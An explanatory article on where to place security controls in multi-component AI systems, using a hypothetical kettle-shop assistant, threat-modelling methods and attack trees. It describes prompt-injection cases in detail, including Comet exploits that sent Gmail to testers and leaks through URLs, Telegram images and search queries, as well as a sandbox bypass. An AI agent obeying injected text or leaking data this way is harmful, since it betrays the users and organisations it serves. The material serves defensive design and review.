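# Control points in the architecture of multi-component AI systems

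## Components, transitions and controls

A multi-component AI system combines one or more trained models with other software, such as document stores, a memory, programs that act on the outside world, and checks on the results. Examples include chat assistants that search the web and coding agents that run commands on a developer's machine. The central model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that extends a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The system's architecture is the plan of its parts and what each passes to the others. A control point is a handover between parts that should be checked because an error or a deception on one side can lead to harm on the other.

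Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where engineers have worked since the early 1970s on building dependable systems from parts they cannot trust.

### Why designers use several parts

Some limits of a single model remain even when the model is made bigger. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, point out that it uses as much computation on an easy request as on a hard one, that its knowledge stops when training stops, and that it cannot reliably do exact calculation or operate an outside service. Splitting the work can also save a lot of money. On 100 school maths problems, a small model running on a local graphics card solved 78%, and only the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per query. In three case studies, multi-component systems came within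 2.5 to 4 percentage points of a single large model's accuracy, with up to 60% less delay and up to 71% lower cost.

Those are best cases, and the paper is about performance rather than safety. Still, they explain why designers keep adding parts, and every added part brings at least one more handover. Gravara and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in routing, where a wrong guess about which model should take a request lowers accuracy however good the models are.

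### The parts and what they hand over

A component is any part of the system that stores, transforms, selects or evaluates something. A transition is a point where data, instructions, authority or a new version passes from one component to another. Transitions cause problems when the receiving component relies on something the sending component never established, so the inventory below lists what each sender establishes and what each receiver relies on.

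The model receives text in its context window, which is everything it can process at one time, and produces more text. Some of this output is an answer for a person, and some is a structured request to run a program. The code that parses the request usually treats it as though the user had made it.

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that developers add to a base model to change its behaviour, for instance to specialise it in refunds. This change produces no message that anyone could inspect, and the rest of the system runs as if the tested base model were still in place.

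Retrieval means searching a store of documents, ranking them by relevance, and copying the best matches into the model's context. The ranking does not measure whether a document is true or harmless, though designers tend to assume that relevant documents are both.

Memory is a store that the system both reads and writes, such as notes on earlier conversations. In later sessions, the system treats these notes as its own knowledge, even when the words came from a stranger's email.

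A router decides which model, agent or tool handles a request, or relays the request to it. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools. Routing a request implies that the chosen handler is the right one, but the handler usually has no way to check this.

Tools are programs that a model can invoke, such as a calculator or a refund function. Connectors are the software that links the system to an outside service, such as a mailbox. An outgoing request carries a valid credential, so the service accepts it as authorised. The result is added to the context, and the model treats it as fact in later steps.

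An evaluator is a model or program that scores outputs or versions. It produces a number or a pass-or-fail result, which determines whether to send an output, retry, or release a version. Whatever acts on that result treats it as if it were the quality itself.

The update process gathers logs, feedback and new data, changes part of the system and deploys the new version. Everything connected to that part relies on the new version behaving like the old one, apart from the intended improvement.

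### One request through a support assistant

A hypothetical online kitchen-appliance shop runs a support assistant with all of these parts. A customer logs in and writes that a £45 kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The web server attaches her account number from the login and passes the message to the router. The router, a small classifier, labels the message a refund request and sends it to the shop's model with a refund adapter loaded.

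Before the model runs, ordinary code assembles its context. It puts in the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the customer's message, then two documents from the retriever: the refund policy and a post about cracked kettles from the shop's public forum. Finally, it adds a note from memory, dating from a chat in March, that this customer prefers refunds to replacements. Staff wrote the instructions and the policy, a stranger wrote the forum post, and the model wrote the note. The model receives all of this as a single string of text.

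The model's first output is a request to look up the order. Code parses it, and a connector queries the order database with the shop's credentials. The returned record contains the price, the date and a free-text delivery note from the courier, all of which go into the context. The model's next output is a request to refund £45. The payment connector forwards this to the payment company, whose servers check the shop's key and send the money. The model then drafts a reply, the evaluator scores the draft against the refund policy, and because the score clears a threshold, the email connector sends it. In this design the evaluator doesn't check the refund, which went out before the evaluator ran.

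Slower transitions begin when the conversation ends. The model writes a two-line summary to memory, and the transcript and the evaluator's score go into a log. At the end of the month, the update process picks the best-scoring transcripts, trains a new refund adapter on them, has the evaluator compare it with the old one, and deploys whichever does better. The retriever's index takes in new forum posts every night. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts changes like these in a separate stage, "learn", which follows the perceiving, planning, acting and reflecting involved in handling a task. A trace of the kettle request would show none of these changes, so a reviewer who follows only requests will miss them.

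Some updates happen outside the shop. Many tools now run behind servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and the publisher can change the code on its own machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67% of the MCP servers counted by the vendor Ox Security ran on the publisher's infrastructure, where customers cannot verify what code is running. Ox Security sells security products and was tracking suspicious components, so the share may not hold more generally.

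### Trust boundaries, and the one inside the context

A trust boundary is a line on the map where the level of trust changes, so whatever crosses it needs a check. Microsoft's training text for security architects, *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, calls for authentication (who sent this?), authorisation (may they do it?) and validation (is the content acceptable?) at every crossing. On the shop's map, boundaries run between the customer and the router, between the model and the payment connector, between the shop and the payment company, and between the training pipeline and the live service. Another lies within the model's context, between the refund policy and the forum post. Code can label these two texts before they enter the context, but it cannot ensure that the model treats them differently.

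Attackers exploit that gap through prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model as data but that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Security writers call this indirect injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later reads. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. Attackers could use both the shop's forum and the courier's delivery note for indirect injection.

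That title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw. In the 1990s, attackers found that they could type fragments of SQL, a database query language, into web forms and have the database run them. The solution was the parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this does not work for prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell command from content, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C notes that a model only predicts the next token and does not handle data and instructions separately.

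Developers mark the parts of a context with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of those tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, to tell the tags apart. Since the words never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Yet when they applied it to a real conversation, it sorted the text by style. Passages that sounded like the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under user tags. This was a case study of one conversation and one model, followed by similar checks on others. The result fits the view in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*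 (2026) that delimiters, role labels and warnings are good practice but do not make a hard boundary.

Training narrows the gap without closing it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes work in which stock attacks on specially retrained agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of a set of 40 deliberately hard cases. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports the same conclusion from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The lifecycle survey treats better separation as an open research problem and includes typed regions of context among the candidate solutions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google,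 Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that depends on the model. It adds that, even if this conjecture is wrong, a model that ignores every planted instruction can still act on a planted falsehood, such as a wrong account number in a document it had good reason to read.

### Kinds of control

A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a harmful transition. For example, code can prevent excessive refunds by rejecting any that are larger than the price of the order. An alert can detect when refunds in one hour exceed the usual number, but someone still has to respond to it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace preventing one. Their example was a flimsy cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, which a thief cannot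 break into without leaving damage. They found this approach rare in computing because a clever intruder can also undo the record. Detection is more useful as an early warning. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

Who or what makes the decision matters as much as when it is made. A sentence in the shop's system prompt that forbids refunds above £50 is a model-based control, because it depends on a model's judgement and works only with some probability. A second model that reads each request and flags suspicious ones is also a model-based control. A £50 limit in the payment connector's code is an enforced control, because it runs outside the model and no model output can switch it off. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why a second model that checks the first is still not an enforced control. Nobody can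 write down exactly which requests it will allow, so nobody can prove that it carries out the intended policy. It is also vulnerable to adversarial text.

Model-based controls are still useful. Only a model can judge whether a reply is rude or whether a complaint about a kettle is plausible, and a filter that stops most attacks leaves fewer for later controls to handle. But where the remaining failures would be intolerable, the last check should be an enforced control that does not depend on the component the attacker is trying to fool.

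### What makes a control real

Putting a control in code outside the model helps, but plenty of such code fails to protect anything. The classic test comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that a legitimate user might write a hostile program. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for it.

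- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs have become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

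Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But programs called on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. The supervisor itself could not qualify as the reference monitor because, with its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson was also wary of relying on test attacks, because they can find flaws but a failed attack does not show that the system is secure.

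The same three requirements fit a gateway between a model and its tools. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one, called ARM, that every tool call must pass through. It runs as a separate process whose rules the agent cannot modify, and its four layers of rules are deterministic, so engineers can test each on its own. Every call passes through ARM only if there is no other route to the tools, which a reviewer would have to confirm for each installation.

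Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check for authority on every access to every object. They said this covers initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, which for the shop means loading an adapter, rebuilding the index and restoring memory from a backup. They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Their principle of least privilege gives every program and user only the permissions that the job requires. The shop's payment key, for example, should only be able to refund an order to the card that paid for it. A system should also refuse by default and list what it permits, since a mistake in that list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice, while a gap in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed.

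Least privilege does not settle every case, because a program can use a legitimate permission for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills. Hardy observed that the output code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone granted the compiler the extra permission. The compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and authorises its use, so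 that the user must supply the authority along with the name.

The shop's assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the shop's payment key and takes requests from customers. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, since no fix for the model removes the confusion. He relays the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The refund tool should therefore take the account number from the login session and never from the model's output, so that no text can direct the model to refund somebody else's order.

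An agent limited to a customer's own orders can still be misled into refunding one on a false story. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested this kind of misuse with a file-managing agent behind an external monitor. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered or unsigned records and allowed no deletions outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials. The paper presents these results as proof that the code is correct, not as an estimate of robustness. In 31 of 42 trials that misled the agent into misusing authority it properly held, the agent deleted files inside the permitted scope. *Agenra* (2026) adds that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy, and that if a trusted directory has been corrupted, a monitor following its policy correctly will approve a message to the wrong address.

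### Where to place a control

No team can put a full check at every transition, so a reviewer needs a way to choose which transitions get one. The reviewer can make most of these choices by asking five questions.

One question about a transition is whether trust changes. Both the courier's note and the customer's message cross a trust boundary. Another is whether authority rises. A request to the payment connector starts as text and ends with the shop's power to move money, as in the confused deputy problem. A third is whether state persists. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that an ordinary injection usually ends with the conversation, whereas a false entry in memory may reappear weeks later in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker.

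When a check must run depends on whether the effect can be undone. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents, separates changes to the system's own state from effects on other people. The monitor can stage a change to a file and discard it if a later check fails. An email can't be undone once sent, so it must be held until the check finishes.

The last question is whether another path bypasses the check. It is the easiest to get wrong because the answer depends on other parts of the map. Saltzer and Schroeder advised minimizing shared mechanisms, since each is a possible channel between users who should be separate. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, test agents had no direct route to the internet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they reached it through a shared service for downloading software packages,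 which could make outside requests on their behalf.

Here are the answers for the invented shop.

| Transition | Trust changes? | Authority rises? | State persists? | Can it be undone? | Another path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post or delivery note enters the context | Yes | Not yet | Only if copied to memory | Yes, before any action | Any other text the model reads |
| Refund request reaches the payment connector | Yes | Yes, to the shop's key | Yes, in the accounts | Only if the customer repays | A store-credit tool with no limit |
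| Reply goes out by email | Yes | Yes, it carries the shop's name | Yes, in the customer's inbox | No | A chat window that skips the evaluator |
| Summary goes into memory | Yes | Yes, a customer's words become the shop's notes | Yes | Yes, if each note records its source | Imports from older systems |
| New adapter enters service | Yes | Yes, it shapes every refund request | Yes | The version can, its past refunds cannot | A manual upload by staff |

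An injection enters at the first row of the table, where the shop can enforce the least because the model has to read the text to do its job. Filters and labels help there, but the controls that must still work when the model is wrong belong further down, at the refund, the email, the memory write and the release.

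## Reviewing a design by tracing data flows

The table for the kettle shop started from an existing map of the shop, but somebody has to draw that map, and drawing it often reveals transitions that nobody had thought about. An architecture review is a structured examination of a system's design, from diagrams, documents, configuration or code, to find missing or weak controls. Security engineers call it threat modelling when the reviewer asks how an attacker or an accident could cause harm through the flows on the map. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a reference on threats to AI agents, borrows four questions for threat modelling from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what is the team building, what could go wrong with it, what will the team do about that, and was the work good enough?

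### From an inventory to a list of crossings

The reviewer begins with an inventory of the system's components. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure for AI agents, includes models, data stores, tools, interfaces for people, infrastructure and outside services. The shop's inventory consists of the parts already described, from the router to the training pipeline.

The next step is a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. In the shop's diagram, the router and the model are processes, the memory and the order database are stores, and the customer, the courier and the payment company are outside parties. The reviewer labels each arrow with the data it carries, the protocol, and the encryption and authentication used. One arrow runs from the courier to the order database, and another runs from the database into the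 model's context. Together, these arrows let the courier write text that the model reads, though nobody at the shop thinks of the courier as a user of the assistant.

Once the trust boundaries are on the drawing, the reviewer checks every arrow that crosses one. The MAESTRO process has seven checks for each crossing, which cover the caller's identity, the caller's permission, input validation, output encoding (so that nothing downstream runs the output as a command), encryption, rate limits, and logging. The shop's payment connector might pass most of these and still fail on permission if it accepted any order number that the model wrote. The reviewer also records implicit trust, where a component accepts something that nothing has verified, such as the March note in the assistant's memory about a customer who prefers refunds.

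For each threat, the reviewer then writes down which controls exist. A separate phase compares the claimed controls with the source code, because a diagram may show a check that was never implemented. The team either plans a fix for the residual risk, which is whatever the controls leave uncovered, or accepts it and assigns an owner and a review date. The process also flags any threat with only one control as a single point of failure. This warning is useful, but two controls on the same path can still leave a different path unprotected.

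### Where the boundaries go

Two reviewers can draw different boundaries on the same system, and the boundaries determine which data flows they check. TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), a method from the security firm Trail of Bits, places a boundary wherever a control gates a connection between components, or should gate it under the system's requirements. The second condition matters most, because a diagram with boundaries only at existing controls would not show where controls are missing.

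Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. Reviewers pair each relevant connection, above all those that cross a boundary, with the actors who might misuse it. Trail of Bits calls each pair a threat actor path, and working through the pairs helps reviewers avoid missing one during a free-form conversation with the client. The reviewers use these paths to write threat scenarios, each describing how an adversary could exploit a single boundary crossing. A lightweight review ends with a handful of scenarios and some recommendations. In a comprehensive review, the reviewers combine the scenarios, investigate them further, and rate how severe and how difficult each attack would be. In 2022, reviewers conducting a comprehensive review of Linkerd, which manages traffic between services in a cluster of servers, found a web dashboard with no access control. Anyone who found its address could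 learn a great deal about the software running in the cluster.

Trail of Bits applied the same method to an AI product in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Perplexity had hired the firm to test Comet, its web browser with a built-in assistant, before launch. The testers identified two main zones: the user's machine, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history carried data between the two zones, so the testers concentrated on those tools. They built web pages that made the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to the testers' server when the user asked it to summarise the page.

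Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a finer map for browsers of this kind, with four zones: the chat context, the servers of third parties such as the model's provider, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Because each website has its own zone, the map includes the boundary between Gmail and an attacker's page that the Comet exploits crossed. A map with only the user's machine and the vendor's servers would omit that boundary.

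With the four zones in place, the assistant's tools produce four kinds of unwanted crossing:

- Untrusted text enters the chat context, for example when the assistant fetches a page.
- Private data enters the chat context from a site where the user is logged in.
- Data from the chat context changes something on a site, for instance by logging the user into an account that the attacker owns.
- Data from the chat context leaves for the internet in a request.

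Untrusted text alone can make the assistant repeat a falsehood. If the assistant can also send requests, the attacker can read the conversation. If the assistant can fetch private data as well, the attacker can take whatever the user's logged-in browser can reach. A reviewer who rated each crossing separately would underestimate the risk of all of them.

### Six prompts for each crossing

After listing the crossings, the reviewer needs to know what to look for at each one. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised a set of prompts for this at Microsoft in the 1990s, known by the acronym STRIDE. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, applies the prompts to an AI agent that books business flights. The examples below follow that case.

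| Category | What goes wrong | With the flight-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as somebody else | An employee poses as a colleague, and the agent books with the colleague's profile |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or code | The agent can write to the approvals database and changes the conditions for approval |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action afterwards | The employee denies opening a travel record, and no log shows whether the agent did |
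| Information disclosure | Data reaches people who should not have it | A price query to an airline includes an employee's personal details |
| Denial of service | The service stops working | More requests arrive than the agent's computing power can handle |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers they should not have | The agent has wider access than the employee, who uses it to open records their own login would refuse |

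Bishop Fox finds STRIDE sufficient for a simple version of the agent that only looks up vendors and travel profiles in an internal database, since an ordinary program in its place would face much the same threats. STRIDE becomes harder to apply when the agent also calls airlines, reads company policy and takes part in approvals. The agent is then a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, but reviewers rely on a component's role in the diagram to decide which threats to check. For a data store, they check whether someone could alter or copy it, but not normally whether it could pose as a manager.

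Prompt injection is hard to place in a single STRIDE category. Suppose an airline's reply contains an instruction to skip the approval step. This is partly spoofing, since an outsider's text passes for the company's instruction, and partly elevation of privilege, since the airline gains influence over approvals. STRIDE's categories cover the threat, but a reviewer who had never heard of prompt injection probably wouldn't think of it from the six category names.

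### Layers and threat lists for AI components

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, makes this complaint about STRIDE in general. He argues that it lacks the scope for poisoned training data, for inputs crafted to fool a model, and for several agents acting on one another. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides an AI system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. The kettle shop has something in all of them:

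1. Foundation models: the shop's language model, in which someone may have planted a hidden trigger during training.
2. Data operations: the document index and the memory, which an attacker can fill with false entries.
3. Agent frameworks: the code that assembles the context and parses tool requests, along with any compromised library inside it.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers, where an intruder in one part can move to another.
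5. Evaluation and observability: the evaluator and the logs, which an attacker can skew or use to hide.
6. Security and compliance: keys, access rules and any AI security tools, which cut across the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: customers, outside services and other agents, some of which may be impostors.

Checking each layer helps a reviewer mainly by drawing attention to parts of the system that the traced request doesn't touch. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure, uses that access to put malicious data in the agent's data store, and so corrupts the next model update. At the shop, the same attack would go through the transcripts used to train the refund adapter each month, which a trace of the kettle request leaves out.

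The layers are less helpful for classifying problems. Bishop Fox assigns an agent with excessive permissions to layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another, and notes that it also counts as tampering under STRIDE. The inconsistency does little harm as long as someone records the problem and fixes it. Bishop Fox advises using both frameworks without worrying much about fidelity to either. It adds that some organisations start by assuming that their own agent is an insider threat.

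OWASP's reference instead lists threats without tying them to a method. It describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but cautions that a formal methodology can put off newcomers. It describes 17 threats, from memory poisoning to supply chain compromise, and helps the reader select among them with questions about the agent, such as whether it decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. Some of the threats would be hard to find using STRIDE. For example, an attacker can give human approvers more decisions than they can properly consider. An agent can also store its own false statement, read it back later and build on it. In one of the reference's scenarios, which could happen at the shop almost unchanged, an attacker plants a wrong refund policy in shared memory and other agents start applying it.

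OWASP (2025) also publishes a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with real incidents as examples. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it opens with goal hijacking (malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do), followed by tool misuse and abuse of identity and privilege. *threat taxonomy*, a companion to the MAESTRO process, starts with OWASP's first 15 threats and extends the list to 47. A longer list helps reviewers catch threats they would otherwise miss, but it doesn't show whether a threat has a path to anything valuable in the system under review.

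### Attacks that pass through sound components

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, objects to reviewing a system one component at a time. His example is a company assistant that reads email, retrieves documents and uses tools. The mailbox requires a login, the retriever filters its inputs, only authorised staff can access the system prompt, and the connectors have an allow-list. Each component passes a STRIDE review. But EchoLeak, a Microsoft Copilot flaw that needed no click from the victim, involved a chain of similar steps, each working as designed. Outside text biased what the system retrieved, which changed the model's plan and led to a tool call that gathered data and sent it out.

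This is a fair criticism of a common way of using STRIDE, but less so of STRIDE itself. Schneider grants that applying the six categories to the whole attack path would expose the problem, and he presents his method as an addition to STRIDE. He also sells reviews that use the method, and he supports it with his experience with clients, without a measured comparison.

One way to review a design is to trace possible attacks through it. Reviewers divide the system into five zones: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and messages between agents. They list every point in each zone where an attacker could get in, including tool results and retrieved documents. Then they pick one of these entry points, imagine a concrete attack, and follow it from zone to zone, asking at each step what would stop it and what would happen if that defense failed.

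The most dangerous stories become attack trees. An attack tree puts the harm at the root and breaks it down into the steps that lead there. Some branches belong to an AND, which means the attacker needs all of them, and others to an OR, which means any one will do. To keep the root specific, Schneider states who wants what, and why. In one case, a malicious publisher of an MCP server wants a developer's agent to hand over credentials, so as to release sabotaged code in the developer's name. The publisher needs four things:

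- The developer installs the server.
- Malicious instructions reach the agent, either in the tool's description from the start or through a later change to an approved tool.
- The server can reach the stored credentials.
- The agent can make network calls to the attacker's address.

Blocking any one of these four stops the attack, but blocking one side of the "either … or" leaves the other side open. How useful a control is therefore depends on which branch it blocks. With pinning, a popular control, code stores a fingerprint of the tool's description at approval and compares it at every call. This catches a publisher who rewrites the description but misses one who changes only what the tool does, because the fingerprint still matches. Schneider therefore also wants limits on credentials and network access, which in this tree block branches the attacker needs.

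When the tree is finished, Schneider checks every type of session for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a channel to the outside world. These properties match three of the four crossings on Trail of Bits' browser map, the three that together allow complete theft. Schneider's remedy is to change the architecture so that the session no longer has one of them.

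Schneider also warns against replacing the tree with an auditor's checklist. In May 2026, OWASP published a mapping from its Top 10 to AIUC-1, a standard that auditors use to certify AI agents. OWASP says the mapping identifies only "relevance, not sufficiency", and it listed eight areas where the standard had gaps. A July revision of the standard filled some of them, but still did not require a switch to shut down a compromised agent, or isolation between the part that plans and the part that acts. In his reading, the gaps lie on the boundaries between zones, which multi-step attacks cross.

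### A customer who emails the support agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adds scores to the tree so that a team can compare controls before building them. Its case study uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. The deployment is imaginary but keeps to OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. In it, a solo developer who runs an online booking business gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent reads and answers customers' support emails, and it queries the live customer database through shell commands.

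The analysis starts with the harm and works backwards. The reviewer draws the data flow diagram, lists the assets on it, and asks the owner how bad it would be for the business if each one leaked, changed or became unavailable. For the booking business, this produced seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with a high impact. The paper gives the most detail on the scenario in which a malicious customer steals other customers' records. This attacker has little technical skill but has legitimate access to the system, since anyone may write to customer support.

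The customer sends an email with instructions hidden in an attachment. If the attack works, the agent reads them, looks up other customers' records and sends them out, all within a single turn. The tree has this shape:

- **Other customers' records leave the business** (the attacker needs both branches)
  - The attacker redirects the agent
    - Instructions arrive in a support email or its attachment
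  - The records get out (any path will do)
    - A shell command sends them to a web address
    - The agent emails them
    - The agent's Telegram reply contains an image address with the records inside it, and the Telegram app fetches the image automatically
    - The reply contains a link with the records inside it, and the developer clicks

Each path gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high from a lookup table that combines two judgements: how well the attacker's skill fits what the path requires, and how likely the path is to succeed against the existing controls. For example, a moderate fit gives a high likelihood when no control blocks the path and a low likelihood when an effective control does.

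Within each branch the analyst keeps only the highest likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest path. Across the branches the analyst takes the lowest, because the attack needs both and the harder one holds it back. Multiplying that by the impact gives the risk. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the paper's risk table is plain multiplication:

risk = min(highest way to redirect the agent, highest way out) × impact

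Here is the sum for three sets of controls. The container is a sealed environment with no network access, where OpenClaw can run its shell commands. The allow-list limits whom the agent may email. Output sanitising is code that removes or rewrites any web address with data encoded in it before a reply reaches Telegram.

| | Default | With container | Container, allow-list and sanitising |
|---|---|---|---|
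| Way out: shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Way out: email | High | High | Low |
| Way out: image in Telegram | High | High | Low |
| Way out: link in Telegram | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Highest way out | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Redirecting the agent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower of the two | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Impact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Risk** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The container blocks the shell command as intended, but the risk stays at 9 because OpenClaw's message tool runs outside it, in the gateway. The gateway is the program that links the agent to email and Telegram, and it sits on the host machine. The data flow diagram shows this, while a list of security features with "sandboxing" ticked would not. Adding only the allow-list would also leave the score at 9, because the image path would remain high and the score falls only when every easy way out is closed.

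The likelihood that an attacker redirects the agent stays high throughout, because its job is to read customers' emails. All of the improvement comes from enforced controls at the points where data leaves, which don't depend on the model noticing the attack.

### The same harm without an attacker

In another of the nine scenarios, the agent makes an honest mistake. The developer asks it to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed sales, and the revenue figures are wrong.

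Here too, harm occurs only if the model makes the error and the command changes the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the error as moderately likely and the change as highly likely, since the agent has unrestricted write access. With a high impact, the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only database role lowers the second likelihood to 1 and the risk to 3. The container would not help, because the agent needs access to the database.

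These figures call for caution for two reasons. First, the impact rating comes from deliberate sabotage. The paper rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate, but its method gives each scenario the highest rating that any cause received. With the accidental rating, the risk would start lower, at 4, and still halve to 2. Second, the read-only role would also have stopped the agent from doing what the developer legitimately asked. The paper's other suggestion, holding each change to the database until a person confirms it, would better suit a business that wants the agent to cancel bookings.

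### Closing every path

The booking case shows that a control is well placed only if it covers every path to the harm, and those paths can be obscure. In its browser tests, Trail of Bits got past allow-lists of approved websites by having the assistant request an invented Wikipedia address that contained the stolen data. The browser looks up the address even though the page doesn't exist, and if that lookup is unencrypted, an eavesdropper on the network can read the data. Other tests leaked data through the wording of Google searches.

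Closing such paths one at a time cannot keep up with new ones, so Trail of Bits suggests a rule at the point where they all begin. The browser would keep a list of every site and file whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the assistant may make any request. Once the list contains one site, the assistant may contact only that site, and once it contains two or more, the assistant may contact none, since no one can tell which source shaped the model's output. This adapts the same-origin policy, which keeps one website's code from reading another's data. The rule would cover the Wikipedia trick without anyone having to foresee it. It would also rule out many tasks that involve two websites, and people want such a browser largely for those tasks. Trail of Bits lists the rule among the ideas that need more research.

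A cruder measure, available now, is to run the assistant's tools in a separate browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. This keeps private data out of the chat, but the assistant can no longer use the user's accounts.

### What the tree leaves out

An attack tree contains only the paths that somebody thought of, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, and their own tree may be missing one. According to the appendix, OpenClaw's browser, like its message tool, runs outside the container, which doesn't block its ways of sending data out either. Yet neither of the two added controls, as the paper describes them, would stop the browser from opening an attacker's web address with customer records in it, which is how some of the Comet exploits worked. If that path is open, the highest score for a way out is 3 again and the risk is back at 9. A team in the developer's position would need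 to restrict the browser as well before relying on the lower risk score of 3.

The tree does make such a gap easy to repair, because the analyst can add a new path under one branch and see at once which scenarios it affects. Trail of Bits similarly says that each of its reports includes directions for the client to revise the model as the system changes.

The ratings are expert judgements. MATRA limits disagreement by using a coarse three-level scale and recording a rating for each path, and it proposes calibrating the ratings with data from attack tests or operating logs. Until that is done, the drop from 9 to 3 can be used to rank one design above another, but not to estimate how many attacks would succeed.

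The rule of highest and lowest can understate the risk when several moderate paths exist, as the paper also concedes. If three independent ways out each work 40% of the time, at least one of them will work 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), but the rule scores all three together as a single moderate path. The rule can also overstate the risk. If the attacker needs two independent steps that each succeed 40% of the time, both succeed only 16% of the time, but the rule still scores the pair as moderate. MATRA partly compensates with a second view that counts the exposure across all feasible paths. In that view the container does count as an improvement, since it removes one of the four ways out.

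Van hamme and colleagues have so far applied the method to a single agent. With several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the researchers expect the trees may need extending to follow an attack from agent to agent.

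## Reviewing a design by tracing who controls what

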